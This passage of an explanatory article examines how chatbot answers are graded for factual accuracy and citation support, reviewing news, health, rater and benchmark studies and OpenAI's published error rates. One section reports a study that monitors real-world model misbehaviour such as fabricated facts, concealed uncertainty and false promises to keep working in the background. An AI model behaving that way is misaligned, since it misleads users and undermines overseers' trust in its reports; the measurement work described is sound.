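
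Other critics asked how one AI system can judge another. Webb answers that researchers can measure graders' mistakes and allow for them, and that Google uses such graders itself. This answer is good in principle, but it depends on measuring the mistakes well, so the 25 overviews matter here too.

### Do better-supported answers score higher?

Even if the two verdicts often conflict, poor support could still be a useful warning sign if poorly supported answers were more likely to be wrong. Agnoli and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on health questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic conversations published by OpenAI. GPT-4.1 marked the answers against criteria that doctors wrote for each question, adding points for required content and deducting them for misleading or harmful content.

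The share of an overview's cited statements that had support was almost unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness, with a correlation of 0.01 both for that score and for accuracy alone. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% of the available points, and those with citations scored 39.2%. On short questions the correlation was 0.06, still too weak to be of practical use.

One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that instruction. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write much of its advice from memory and find citations afterwards, like the post-rationalization Wallat and colleagues describe. If so, the quality of the citations would be weak evidence of the quality of the advice.

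However, the accuracy score does not measure the share of claims that are true, because 89% of the points that overviews lost were for missing content and only 11% for stated errors. An overview could be entirely true and fully supported but still score badly because it left out a warning. Mistakes by both graders would also make any real relationship between support and accuracy look weaker. The study shows that a well-supported health overview is not noticeably better by doctors' standards, but a supported claim may still be more likely to be true than an unsupported one.

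### Journalists' ratings of news answers

People rated accuracy and sourcing separately in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Twenty-two news organisations, in 18 countries and 14 languages, each put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity. The questions were based on real searches by the organisations' audiences, and included "Who is the Pope?" and "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" Every prompt began by asking the assistant to use the organisation's own reporting where possible.

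The organisations collected the responses between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and 271 journalists rated 2,709 of them without knowing which assistant had written each one. The journalists answered separate questions about how factually accurate the response was and whether the assistant's sources supported its claims, choosing for each between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

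Of all responses, 31% had significant sourcing problems and 20% had significant accuracy problems, including misquotations. When opinion presented as fact, added editorial comment and missing context are also counted, 45% had at least one significant problem. The EBU published counts for each assistant but no table showing how often accuracy and sourcing problems occurred in the same response. The last column below is calculated from its counts and excludes misquotations.

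| Assistant | Responses | Significant accuracy problem | Significant sourcing problem | Exactly one of the two (possible range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 135 (20%) | 160 (24%) | 4% to 29% |
| Copilot | 675 | 124 (18%) | 104 (15%) | 3% to 34% |
| Gemini | 675 | 94 (14%) | 483 (72%) | 58% to 67% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 111 (16%) | 101 (15%) | 1% to 30% |

Of Gemini's responses, 483 had a significant sourcing problem and 94 had a significant accuracy problem. At least 389 (58%) therefore had a significant sourcing problem but no significant accuracy problem, which sets the lower limit on disagreement. The upper limit comes from the 76% of responses, or at most 516, that had a significant problem of any kind. Since the sourcing and accuracy problems add up to 577, at least 61 responses had both, and at most 455 (67%) had exactly one.

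Across all four assistants, between 16% and 40% of responses had an accuracy problem or a sourcing problem but not both. The assistants also rank differently on the two measures. Gemini had the fewest significant accuracy problems and by far the most sourcing problems, although its lead on accuracy disappears if misquotations are included. For Gemini, checking whether the cited sources supported an answer could not have replaced checking the answer's accuracy. For Perplexity, the two judgements might have agreed on almost every response or disagreed on nearly a third.

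Much of Gemini's poor result comes from missing links. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of responses, and the EBU counted this as a significant sourcing problem. Without those responses, its rate of significant sourcing problems would fall from 72% to about 51%, still more than twice any other assistant's. Gemini also often attributed claims to a broadcaster without linking to it. The EBU thinks the request to use particular sources may have encouraged this, so ordinary users might see it less often.

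Some answers show how the verdict on an answer can differ from the verdict on its cited evidence. Copilot said that a trial of a bird flu vaccine was under way in Oxford and cited a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have supported the statement when it was published, but it could not show that a trial was under way in 2025. ChatGPT gave detailed figures on China's exports that were mostly absent from its two sources, and the Swiss journalist who checked them found it nearly impossible to tell whether they were true.

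That difficulty may have affected the accuracy ratings. Feedback from journalists suggested that checking one response could take several hours, yet they answered "don't know" on accuracy for only 41 of the 2,709 responses (1.5%), whereas Niwa and colleagues' annotators could not decide 29% of claims. If some journalists chose "no issues" when they simply hadn't found an error, poorly sourced answers would look more accurate than they were, because errors in them are harder to find. This would inflate Gemini's accuracy score the most.

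The journalists who rated the answers also had a stake in the results. They worked for publishers whose reporting the assistants use, and one of these publishers, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names helped limit bias, and project teams reviewed every significant problem the journalists reported. That review could remove false alarms but was less likely to catch errors the journalists had missed.

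The BBC had run a similar study on responses from December 2024, which allows a rough comparison with its later results. The share of Gemini responses with significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%, while the share with sourcing problems stayed at about 47%. The methods differed slightly, and the BBC's later sample had only 237 responses across all four assistants, but accuracy seems to have improved without sourcing improving. There appears to have been no new round in 2026, and in July the EBU was still using the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

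### The Tow Center's test of eight search tools

In February 2025 tests of eight AI search tools, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University rated links separately from answers, but the task was itself to identify a source. Its researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, copied an extract from each, and asked every tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results.

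For the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, researchers checked by hand whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of queries incorrectly overall, with error rates from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for xAI's Grok 3.

Naming the right article and publisher roughly corresponds to giving a correct answer, and a working link lets a user verify it. Responses often had one without the other. Grok 3 gave links that led to error pages in 154 of 200 responses, and it often invented an address even when it had identified the article correctly. The opposite also occurred when a tool linked to a copy of the article on Yahoo News, which let a user check the extract but gave the original publisher no credit.

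The Tow Center labelled a response "partially incorrect" both when it had the right article and publisher but a dead link and when it had the right publisher but the wrong article, so its labels don't show how often each happened. The user has the right answer only in the first case. The Tow Center released its data, so other researchers may be able to separate such cases. But tracing an extract is a different task from answering a factual question, and the Tow Center ran each query only once, so the results are mainly evidence about broken and invented links.

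### What would settle the question

None of these studies judged both correctness and support for the same claims and reported how often each of the four combinations occurred. Oumi came closest, but it judged whether the answer was correct and whether each claim was supported. The EBU's journalists judged accuracy and sourcing for whole responses, so the two problems may concern different sentences.

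A better study would split each response into claims. One group of raters would check whether each claim is true without seeing the chatbot's citations, and another group would check whether the cited page supports it. The researchers would then publish how many claims were true and supported, true but unsupported, false but supported, and false and unsupported, along with how many had no citation and how many the raters could not decide. They would also need to report whether raters saw a passage or the whole page.

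From such a table, researchers could calculate the share of supported claims that are true, which shows how far a user or evaluator can rely on a good citation, and the share of unsupported claims that are false, which shows whether a bad citation should be treated as a warning. Both shares may differ between, say, celebrity birthdays and medical advice, so researchers would need separate tables for different kinds of question.

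If 5% of claims are false but supported, about 460 independently chosen claims would be enough to estimate that share to within two percentage points. In practice, researchers would need more, because claims from the same response tend to share sources and mistakes.

Automatic graders could make a larger study affordable, but they are least reliable for the rarest combinations of the two judgements. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a grader correctly marks all 50 as false but also marks 5% of the true claims as false. It would mark about 98 claims as false, but nearly half of them would be true. Many of the claims it listed as "false but supported" would be true claims with good citations. People should therefore recheck every claim in that category, together with a random sample from the other three.

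## Whether evidence helps raters judge or misleads them

Some people argue that raters should see a chatbot's cited evidence when they judge whether its answer is true, because most raters don't know the subject and would otherwise have to guess. Others worry that a citation makes an answer look as if someone has already checked it, so raters will believe false answers they might have questioned. They would have raters judge whether the answer is true first and look at the citation afterwards.

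Evidence may both help and mislead raters, because a rater can read it or merely notice that it is there. A rater who reads a cited page may find that it contradicts the answer, but the presence of a link can make a rater more confident in the answer whatever the page contains. Researchers have tested both effects, though mostly on members of the public deciding what to believe rather than on trained raters.

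### What people gain from reading the evidence

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some answers included links to three web pages, an explanation, or both. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

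| Chatbot's answer | Answer only | With links | With explanation | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong | 21.8% | 31.8% | 17.2% | 23.1% |

Links helped people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. Explanations made people agree with the chatbot more often whether it was right or wrong. But even with links and no explanation, 68% of participants agreed with the wrong answer. Their average confidence was 5.43 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.92 without links.

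Many participants gained little because they didn't read the pages. Of the 308, 189 never opened a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open any. People who open links may be more careful anyway, so reading may not explain the whole difference. The experiment also favoured evidence because every link led to a real, relevant page. The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong, so the low scores are not typical of everyday questions.

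People read more when the evidence is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people assessed an AI system's verdicts on eight claims. They could open two evidence documents in the same window as each verdict. Only three people never opened any, and 64% opened both for every claim. Participants accepted 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. Everyone could open the documents, so the study can't show how much they helped, but it suggests that evaluators should show raters the text instead of giving them a link.

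### When an explanation is wrong

Raters may also see a language model's reasons for a verdict, especially if they are reviewing a grader's work. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of how this affects raters in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They divided 80 crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, into five groups of 16. Each person judged 20 claims that other people had written to fool readers, half of them false. One group saw only the claims. The other four also saw, respectively, ten Wikipedia passages, an explanation by GPT-3.5, both of these, and a pair of GPT-3.5 arguments for and against the claim.

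People who saw only the claims were right 59% of the time. Passages raised this to 73% and GPT-3.5's explanations to 74%, but people took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with passages. These averages don't show how people did when GPT-3.5 reached the wrong verdict, so the table divides the claims by whether its explanation was correct, even for groups that never saw it.

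| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was correct | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

People did worse with a wrong explanation than with no help. Adding the passages didn't clearly solve the problem, since the rise from 35% to 43% could be chance in groups this small. Showing both sides reduced the harm, but people then did worse on claims where a single explanation would have been correct.

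GPT-3.5 is outdated, but *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with a newer model. The researchers gave 162 people 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group also received the full article, another the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third an explanation from a second AI system. The researchers had told this system to justify each answer, but it sometimes objected to wrong ones.

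Irons and colleagues report overall accuracy and the share of answers that people accepted. These two figures are enough to estimate *c*, the share of wrong answers each group caught: *c* = (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the explanation group, this gives (0.808 − 0.865 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 41%.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
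| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers accepted (calculated) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Average time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but an evaluator using them as raters would have reported very different error rates. People with the full article rejected 28.5% of the answers, close to the 30% that were actually wrong. Those with paragraphs rejected 35.3%, and those with explanations rejected 13.5%.

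"Correct" here meant faithful to the article, so the experiment tested judgements of support more than judgements of truth. It is still a reason to show raters the source text and hide any model's argument about it.

### Citations that people don't open

In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), users put their own questions to two unnamed chatbots with web search and voted for the better response. The researchers collected more than 12,000 votes and found that responses with more citations tended to win. In a subset of about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim it was cited for. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly (a coefficient of 0.273) as supporting ones (0.285).

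This correlation doesn't show that irrelevant citations caused users to prefer a response. Users also preferred longer responses, which may contain more citations of both kinds. In addition, they were asked which response they preferred, not whether it was true.

Randomised experiments give stronger evidence that citations themselves raise trust. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 people in the United States AI-generated search results on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. Adding references increased trust, and broken or invented references increased it as much as valid ones.

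In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask their own questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Some participants received random citations taken from other people's questions, and they trusted these answers less than answers with relevant citations. This seems to conflict with Li and Aral's result. The difference may be because an address from an unrelated question looks odd, while an invented reference can look relevant. Participants checked citations on fewer than 10% of the answers that had them, and checking meant only hovering over a citation to see its address.

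None of this proves that citations make people miss errors, because trusting an answer is different from judging it to be correct. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because its 5,151 participants judged how accurate a chatbot's response was. Each person saw a screenshot of one response about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. One wrong response recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave doses of the drug several times too high.

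People rated correct responses only slightly higher than wrong ones, with averages of 3.78 and 3.63 on a five-point scale. Labels expressing high or low confidence made about as much difference, with averages of 3.77 and 3.62. Responses with source icons averaged 3.79, but their lead over the other designs could be chance. The responses were shown as screenshots, so the experiment shows how people judge when they can't open the sources to check them.

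### What rating order and blinding can do

Blinding means withholding information from raters that could bias their verdicts. An evaluator can hide the evidence, the name of the chatbot, other raters' verdicts, or the fact that a machine wrote the text. Li and Aral found that people trusted the same information less when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it appeared as ordinary search results, so a study that compares chatbots with human writers should hide who wrote each text.

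If raters judge whether an answer is true before they see its citation, the citation can't influence that verdict, but the verdict may influence how they judge the citation. A rater who has just decided that an answer is false may read its source more harshly, and one who has decided that it is true may overlook a gap in the source's support. Using different people for the two judgements avoids this. Asking about truth first also gives little protection if raters can see the evidence from the start, as Sparrow's raters apparently could.

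None of these experiments compares one rating order with another. The closest evidence is from the screenshot experiment, where Warren and colleagues told participants whether the response was correct and then measured trust again. The different labels no longer affected trust. This suggests that raters who have already established whether a response is correct are harder to mislead. But the participants were told this, whereas raters have to work it out and may get it wrong.

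Raters can also judge poorly when the evidence is hidden. In the test by Si and colleagues, people who had only the claims did little better than guessing. A blinded rater therefore needs web access and enough time to search, and may still miss an obscure page that the chatbot found. One solution is to have raters record a verdict before they see the evidence, then show them the evidence and let them revise the verdict. The evaluator keeps both verdicts and can count how many changed for the better or worse.

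Hiding a source's name can create new biases. When Warren and colleagues hid the publishers of their evidence documents, participants tried to guess each document's reliability from its format and use of statistics. Raters need the publisher's name to judge whether a claim is true, but not to judge only whether a passage supports it.

### An experiment that would measure the effect

To measure how evidence affects raters, researchers could show them the same chatbot responses and vary only the accompanying evidence. Subject experts would first decide whether each response was true, using their own sources and without seeing the chatbot's citations. The researchers would then randomly assign raters to see the responses with or without the evidence. Both groups would have the same instructions, time limit and web access. A third group could see the responses with irrelevant citations, which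 would separate the effect of having a citation from the effect of reading a good one.

The researchers should report the share of false answers that raters caught and the share of true answers that they accepted. A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between the two, as it did for Irons and colleagues. They should also report results separately for answers that the evidence supports and those it doesn't. Evidence should help raters most when it contradicts a false answer. It is most likely to mislead them when it supports a false answer, as the mistaken travel page about the Eiffel Tower did, or when a bad citation leads them to reject a true answer.

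The sample needs plenty of false responses. Suppose raters catch 70% of false responses without evidence and 80% with it. The researchers would need about 290 judgements of false responses in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If only 5% of responses were false, each group would have to judge about 5,800 responses. Adding extra false responses would reduce that total, but the share of false responses in the experiment would then not measure the chatbot's error rate. The researchers would need still more judgements if the same raters or responses appeared repeatedly.

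### How to measure agreement between raters

Studies often report agreement between raters as a sign that their verdicts are reliable. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same verdict, but this can be high by chance. If nearly every claim is supported, two raters who mark almost everything "supported" without reading will agree nearly all the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement by chance. It compares how often the raters disagreed with how often they would disagree if all their labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the first rate to the second, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If two raters judge ten claims and disagree about one, alpha depends on how they labelled the other nine.

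| | Evenly mixed | Mostly supported | Almost all supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say supported | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Both raters say unsupported | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Raters disagree | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Percentage agreement | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 52% | 27% | 10% |
| Alpha | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |

In the middle column, the raters used "supported" 17 times and "unsupported" three times. Two labels drawn at random from these 20 would differ with probability 2 × 17 × 3 / (20 × 19) = 0.27, so alpha is 1 − 0.10 / 0.27 = 0.63. In the last column, the raters agreed on 90% of the claims but never agreed that a claim was unsupported, so there is no sign that they can recognise an unsupported claim. This problem gets worse as chatbots make fewer errors.

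In *VISTA*, three linguistics students labelled the chatbot's claims with an agreement (alpha) of 0.832. They chose between five labels, including one for opinions and one for abstentions. They could edit the list of claims that a language model had drafted, and on average two students shared 75% of the claims that either of them listed. The alpha covers only claims that the students had listed in nearly the same words, so it leaves out some of their disagreement about what the chatbot had claimed.

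Agreement on whether an answer is true is harder to find in published studies. Niwa and colleagues found 94% agreement, but their raters already had the passage that settled the question. A fair test would have each rater search for evidence separately.

Even careful raters can interpret the same instructions differently. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn worked through WebGPT's rating procedure and found many cases where the instructions were ambiguous or led to a misleading verdict. Dunn removed the exceptions for common sense and common knowledge and wrote stricter procedures that relied on reputable sources.

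Dunn then looked for false claims that would pass. One was that scientists had conclusively shown the existence of precognition, a supposed paranormal ability to know the future. It passed even when the procedure required several reputable sources and another that the rater had found independently. An encyclopaedia entry, a news article and books by academics could all be read as supporting the claim, and such sources dominated the search results. Dunn chose the example to defeat the procedure, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it shows how raters could follow the same instructions, find the same pages and all reach the same false verdict.

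### Crowd workers, experts and graders

In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 judged 59.5% of the claims correctly without passages, and crowd workers judged 59% correctly. With the same kind of passages, the model reached 78% and the workers 73%. The passages helped both, but neither was reliable enough to serve as the standard for the other. Workers who saw the model's explanation scored 74%, slightly less than they would have scored by always copying its verdict.

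Newer models grade better, but their scores need the same correction for chance as human agreement does. In *VISTA*, GPT-5 matched the students' consensus on whether a whole response was supported 92.5% of the time. A program that marked every response as unsupported would have matched it 83.3% of the time, because most responses contained at least one unsupported claim or opinion. On single claims with five possible labels, GPT-5 matched the students 81.5% of the time, and Mistral-7B, a much smaller model, 65.4%. Graders with fairly similar scores on whole responses can therefore differ widely in how well they judge single claims.

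There is less evidence on how crowd workers compare with subject experts. In Rashkin and colleagues' study, two authors checked the raters, but they were experts in the test, not in the subjects of the responses. Miroyan and colleagues asked three expert annotators to review 100 user votes. Excluding ties, the experts agreed with the users 68% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. That figure measures agreement about preference, and only the users knew what they had wanted from their questions.

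The choice of judge should therefore depend on the task. Crowd workers can compare a short passage with a claim, as long as the instructions are strict about details such as names. Judging whether a specialist claim is true requires experts, particularly where good sources disagree or a general reader can't tell which source to trust. Graders can cover far more responses than either. Dunn suggests testing human raters on difficult cases with known answers before they start, and an evaluator could give a grader the same test.

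### When a person and a grader disagree

When two judges reach different verdicts, the disagreement alone doesn't show which one is wrong, and sometimes both are. The judges may have read different pages, understood the claim differently, or followed different rules about opinions and missing evidence.

*VISTA* gives an idea of how common these causes are, though it compares two sets of human labels. The students disagreed with the original labels on 60 of 227 responses. In 34 cases, the first author concluded that the original raters had missed an unsupported or contradicted claim. Another 18 concerned opinions or expressions of uncertainty, which the students had to label separately. More careful reading would not have removed these 18 disagreements, because they were about the rules. In six cases the earlier conversation supported the response, and in two the text was garbled. The students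 worked claim by claim, which may have led them to notice more errors.

If both judges record the page and passage they used, a reviewer can often quickly find why they disagree. The reviewer should see the two verdicts in random order, without knowing which came from the grader. The reviewer should also see the passages the grader relied on but not its explanation, because fluent explanations made people miss errors in experiments by Irons and colleagues and by Si and colleagues. The GPT-5 system card doesn't say whether OpenAI's reviewers, who tended to side with the grader, knew which verdicts were the grader's.

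Reviewing only disagreements also misses errors that both judges overlooked. Suppose 60 of 1,000 claims are false. The person and the grader both catch 35, the grader alone catches ten, the person alone catches five, and both miss ten. A perfect review of the disagreements would raise the known errors to 50, so the evaluator would report an error rate of 5% instead of 6%. Checking a random sample of 200 claims that both judges passed would uncover only about two of the missing ten, enough to reveal the problem but not to measure it well.

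An evaluator can get a better measure by planting errors, such as a changed date in a true claim, and counting how often the person and the grader each notice them. This shows directly which of the two misses more, although planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

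## Which questions count as a natural sample

Even with perfect grading, a chatbot's measured error rate applies only to the questions in the sample. In one test without browsing, OpenAI gave seven models three sets of questions. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, every model had an error rate at least three times as high on the FActScore biographies as on LongFact's questions about broad concepts, and for one model it was 16 times as high. All the answers were graded in the same way, so the difference came from the questions.

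A correctness rate depends on both the chatbot and the questions it is asked. OpenAI reports that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were wrong when it could browse the web and was given prompts like those in real ChatGPT conversations. Without web access, it answered 40% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly. Browsing explains part of that gap, as does the fact that the first figure counts claims and the second counts whole answers, but SimpleQA's questions are also much harder than most.

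To learn how often ordinary users get a wrong answer, an evaluator would ideally draw questions at random from everything users ask. Only the companies that run chatbots can come close to this, so other researchers rely on substitutes.

### Who asks the questions

| Source | Who asks | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid participants | People whom researchers recruit and tell to ask factual questions | Questions that matter to the person asking, or that they would not ask under observation |
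| Public chat logs | Users who agree to have their chats published | Private matters and anything newer than the log |
| A company's own traffic | The chatbot's actual users | Users of other chatbots |
| Search queries | People typing into a search engine | Follow-ups and questions that need a long explanation |
| Benchmarks | Question writers or a language model | Questions without a settled answer |
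| Conversations flagged as wrong | Users who noticed an error and reported it | Errors that nobody noticed, and most correct answers |

Paid participants can ask whatever comes to mind, whereas someone with a new prescription has a particular question and may act on the answer. But paid participants can also have personal reasons for asking. One of Sparrow's participants asked about synaesthesia because they had it and were worried about it.

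A company's own traffic is the closest to a natural sample, but the company still has to decide which conversations to include. Many, such as exchanges of greetings, contain no factual question. Suppose half the responses in a sample make no factual claims and 10% of the rest contain a major error. The response-level error rate is then 5%, although a user who asks for facts faces a 10% risk. Including the responses without claims doesn't change the claim-level error rate, because they contain no claims to count. A random sample of conversations also gives the most weight to the heaviest users, so it describes the typical conversation better than the typical user.

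Companies also remove personal details from conversations before analysing them, which can distort the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports an apparent rise in "fabricated facts" compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking, but adds that this removal may have caused false alarms. For example, a grader might think the chatbot had invented a name that the user had supplied.

### Whether public chats can stand in for private ones

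Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's traffic, but they can download WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their chats released without identifying details.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, two OpenAI researchers, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), tested whether WildChat predicts how often models misbehave in real ChatGPT use. They picked about 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had five OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, write a new final reply to each. GPT-5 Thinking then checked the replies for 19 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content and false promises to keep working in the background. For comparison, they estimated the real rates from roughly 200,000 or more ChatGPT conversations per model.

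For the three newest models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. A behaviour predicted from WildChat to occur in 0.1% of replies might really occur in 0.03% or 0.3%. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. These are large errors, but the real rates varied by a factor of up to about 10,000, so the predictions could still separate common failures from rare ones. They also ranked the models in roughly the right order within each category, with an average rank correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order.

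Predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agent-like use, in which a model uses tools or carries out long tasks. The average error in these categories was about 37 times as large as in the others. A few very large errors probably explain most of this difference, since the six categories make up almost a third of the predictions and only 5% of all predictions were off by more than a factor of 11.

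Of these six categories, "fabricated facts" and "concealed uncertainty" are the closest to correctness, but neither measures it. The study tracked misbehaviour, and a model can be wrong without misbehaving. For example, if a model says the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 because it learned the wrong date in training, its answer is incorrect but it has not made anything up.

This study therefore doesn't show how well WildChat would predict a correctness rate. Factual errors might be easier to predict because they are much more common than most of the behaviours in the study. But factual questions also go out of date. A 2023 question about the latest iPhone now has a different answer, and newer models' training data includes more about the events of that year. OpenAI could test how well WildChat predicts the rate by running its grader for factual errors on the WildChat replies and on real ChatGPT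 replies from the same models.

WildChat also has few follow-up questions. In the sample that Sheahan and Carroll used, about 67% of conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat's great advantage is that anyone can use it to test any chatbot. Sheahan and Carroll tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of its prompts, which they could not have done with private conversations.

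### How SimpleQA selects for difficulty

SimpleQA includes only questions that drew at least one wrong response out of four. This filter can raise the error rate a great deal, even if the question writers don't set out to ask anything obscure.

Suppose 1,000 questions are filtered to keep only those that at least one of four model responses gets wrong. Models get 900 easy questions wrong 5% of the time and 100 hard ones wrong half the time, so the average error rate is 9.5%. If the four responses are independent, an easy question has a 19% chance of being kept (1 − 0.95⁴) and a hard one has a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴). About 167 easy questions and 94 hard ones remain. The same models would get 21% of the remaining questions wrong, more than twice the original rate.

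SimpleQA is therefore likely to overstate how often ordinary users get wrong answers from a model that answers from memory. For a model with web search, it could overstate or understate the error rate. A fact that is hard to remember may be easy to look up, and every SimpleQA question is supposed to have one short, undisputed answer. Many real searches, such as one for the best cheap phone, have no such answer. Google's AI Overviews were correct on 91% of Oumi's SimpleQA searches. Google is right that the questions are unrepresentative, but its overviews could be more or less accurate on ordinary searches.

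*WildHallucinations* (Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which Sheahan and Carroll list among several tests built from WildChat, has models write about people, places and other things that users mentioned in real chats. It should measure models' knowledge of the subjects people bring up better than FActScore, which covers 183 people who all have Wikipedia pages. However, it takes only the topics from the chats, not the users' questions. Someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower may want to know whether the lifts are running, and a model that can write an accurate paragraph about the tower may still get that wrong.

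### OpenAI's figures from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5

OpenAI has published factuality results for several models since GPT-5, but it has changed the questions over time. The table gives the improvements reported in *Introducing GPT-5.2*, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the GPT-5.5 system card and *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026). "High-stakes" prompts concern subjects such as medicine, law and finance, and "user-flagged" prompts come from conversations in which users reported a factual error.

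| Model | Prompts | Reported improvement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking (December 2025) | ChatGPT queries, with search | 30% fewer responses with errors than GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | High-stakes | Error rate 26.8% lower with web access and 19.7% lower without, compared with earlier models |
| GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) | User-flagged | Error rate 22.5% lower with web access and 9.6% lower without |
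| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | User-flagged | Responses contain an error 3% less often than GPT-5.4's |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | High-stakes | 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May 2026) | User-flagged | 37.3% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant |

For GPT-5.2, OpenAI still used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes GPT-5.2 Thinking as about as accurate as its predecessors or slightly better, whereas the announcement reported a 30% improvement. The difference may be because the announcement's figure comes from a test at maximum reasoning effort. With browsing, the model's error rate was below 1% in each of five fields, including law, tax and current events.

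OpenAI put most of the other GPT-5.2 results in charts, and news coverage gives some of the values. Aigazine reports that 0.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's claims were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses contained a major error. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025) quotes 10.9% from Mashable and notes that the rate falls with browsing. The model therefore probably makes a major error in 10.9% of responses without web access and 5.8% with it.

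Aigazine's figures for the older GPT-5 Thinking are more surprising. Aigazine reported errors in 1.1% of the model's claims and 7.3% of its responses. Four months earlier, OpenAI had reported 4.5% and 4.8%, also on prompts like those in real conversations. The error rate per claim had fallen by three quarters even though the rate per response had risen by half.

A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain this. In August, gpt-5-thinking made about 7.5 claims per response. At that length, an error rate of 1.1% gives 0.083 wrong claims per response. For 7.3% of responses to contain a major error, nearly every wrong claim would have to be major and in a different response. More probably, the responses were longer, or OpenAI had changed the prompts or how the grader counts claims. Any of these would make it misleading to plot August's 4.5% and December's 0.8% on the same line.

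In 2026, OpenAI's published results shifted to harder prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* describes three sets: high-stakes prompts, user-flagged conversations, and prompts representative of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations. The fact-heavy set seems closest to a natural sample of information-seeking dialogue, but OpenAI warns that none of the results show how common errors are in everyday use. OpenAI also now counts responses with any factual error, whereas for GPT-5.2 it counted only those with a major one.

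On high-stakes prompts, GPT-5.3 Instant had an error rate 26.8% lower than earlier models with web access, and GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer false claims than GPT-5.3 Instant. These figures can be combined into a 65% reduction (1 − 0.732 × 0.475) only if both tests used the same prompts, grader and web settings, and OpenAI doesn't say that they did. The combined figure also wouldn't show how often the model is wrong, since a 52.5% reduction could take an error rate from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to 0.95%.

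The wording of results can also be misleading. OpenAI states that GPT-5.5's claims are "23% more likely to be factually correct" than GPT-5.4's on user-flagged prompts. Taken literally, this is impossible if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, because more than 100% of GPT-5.5's would have to be correct. OpenAI probably means that the claims are 23% less likely to be wrong. Responses with errors fell by only 3% because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per response.

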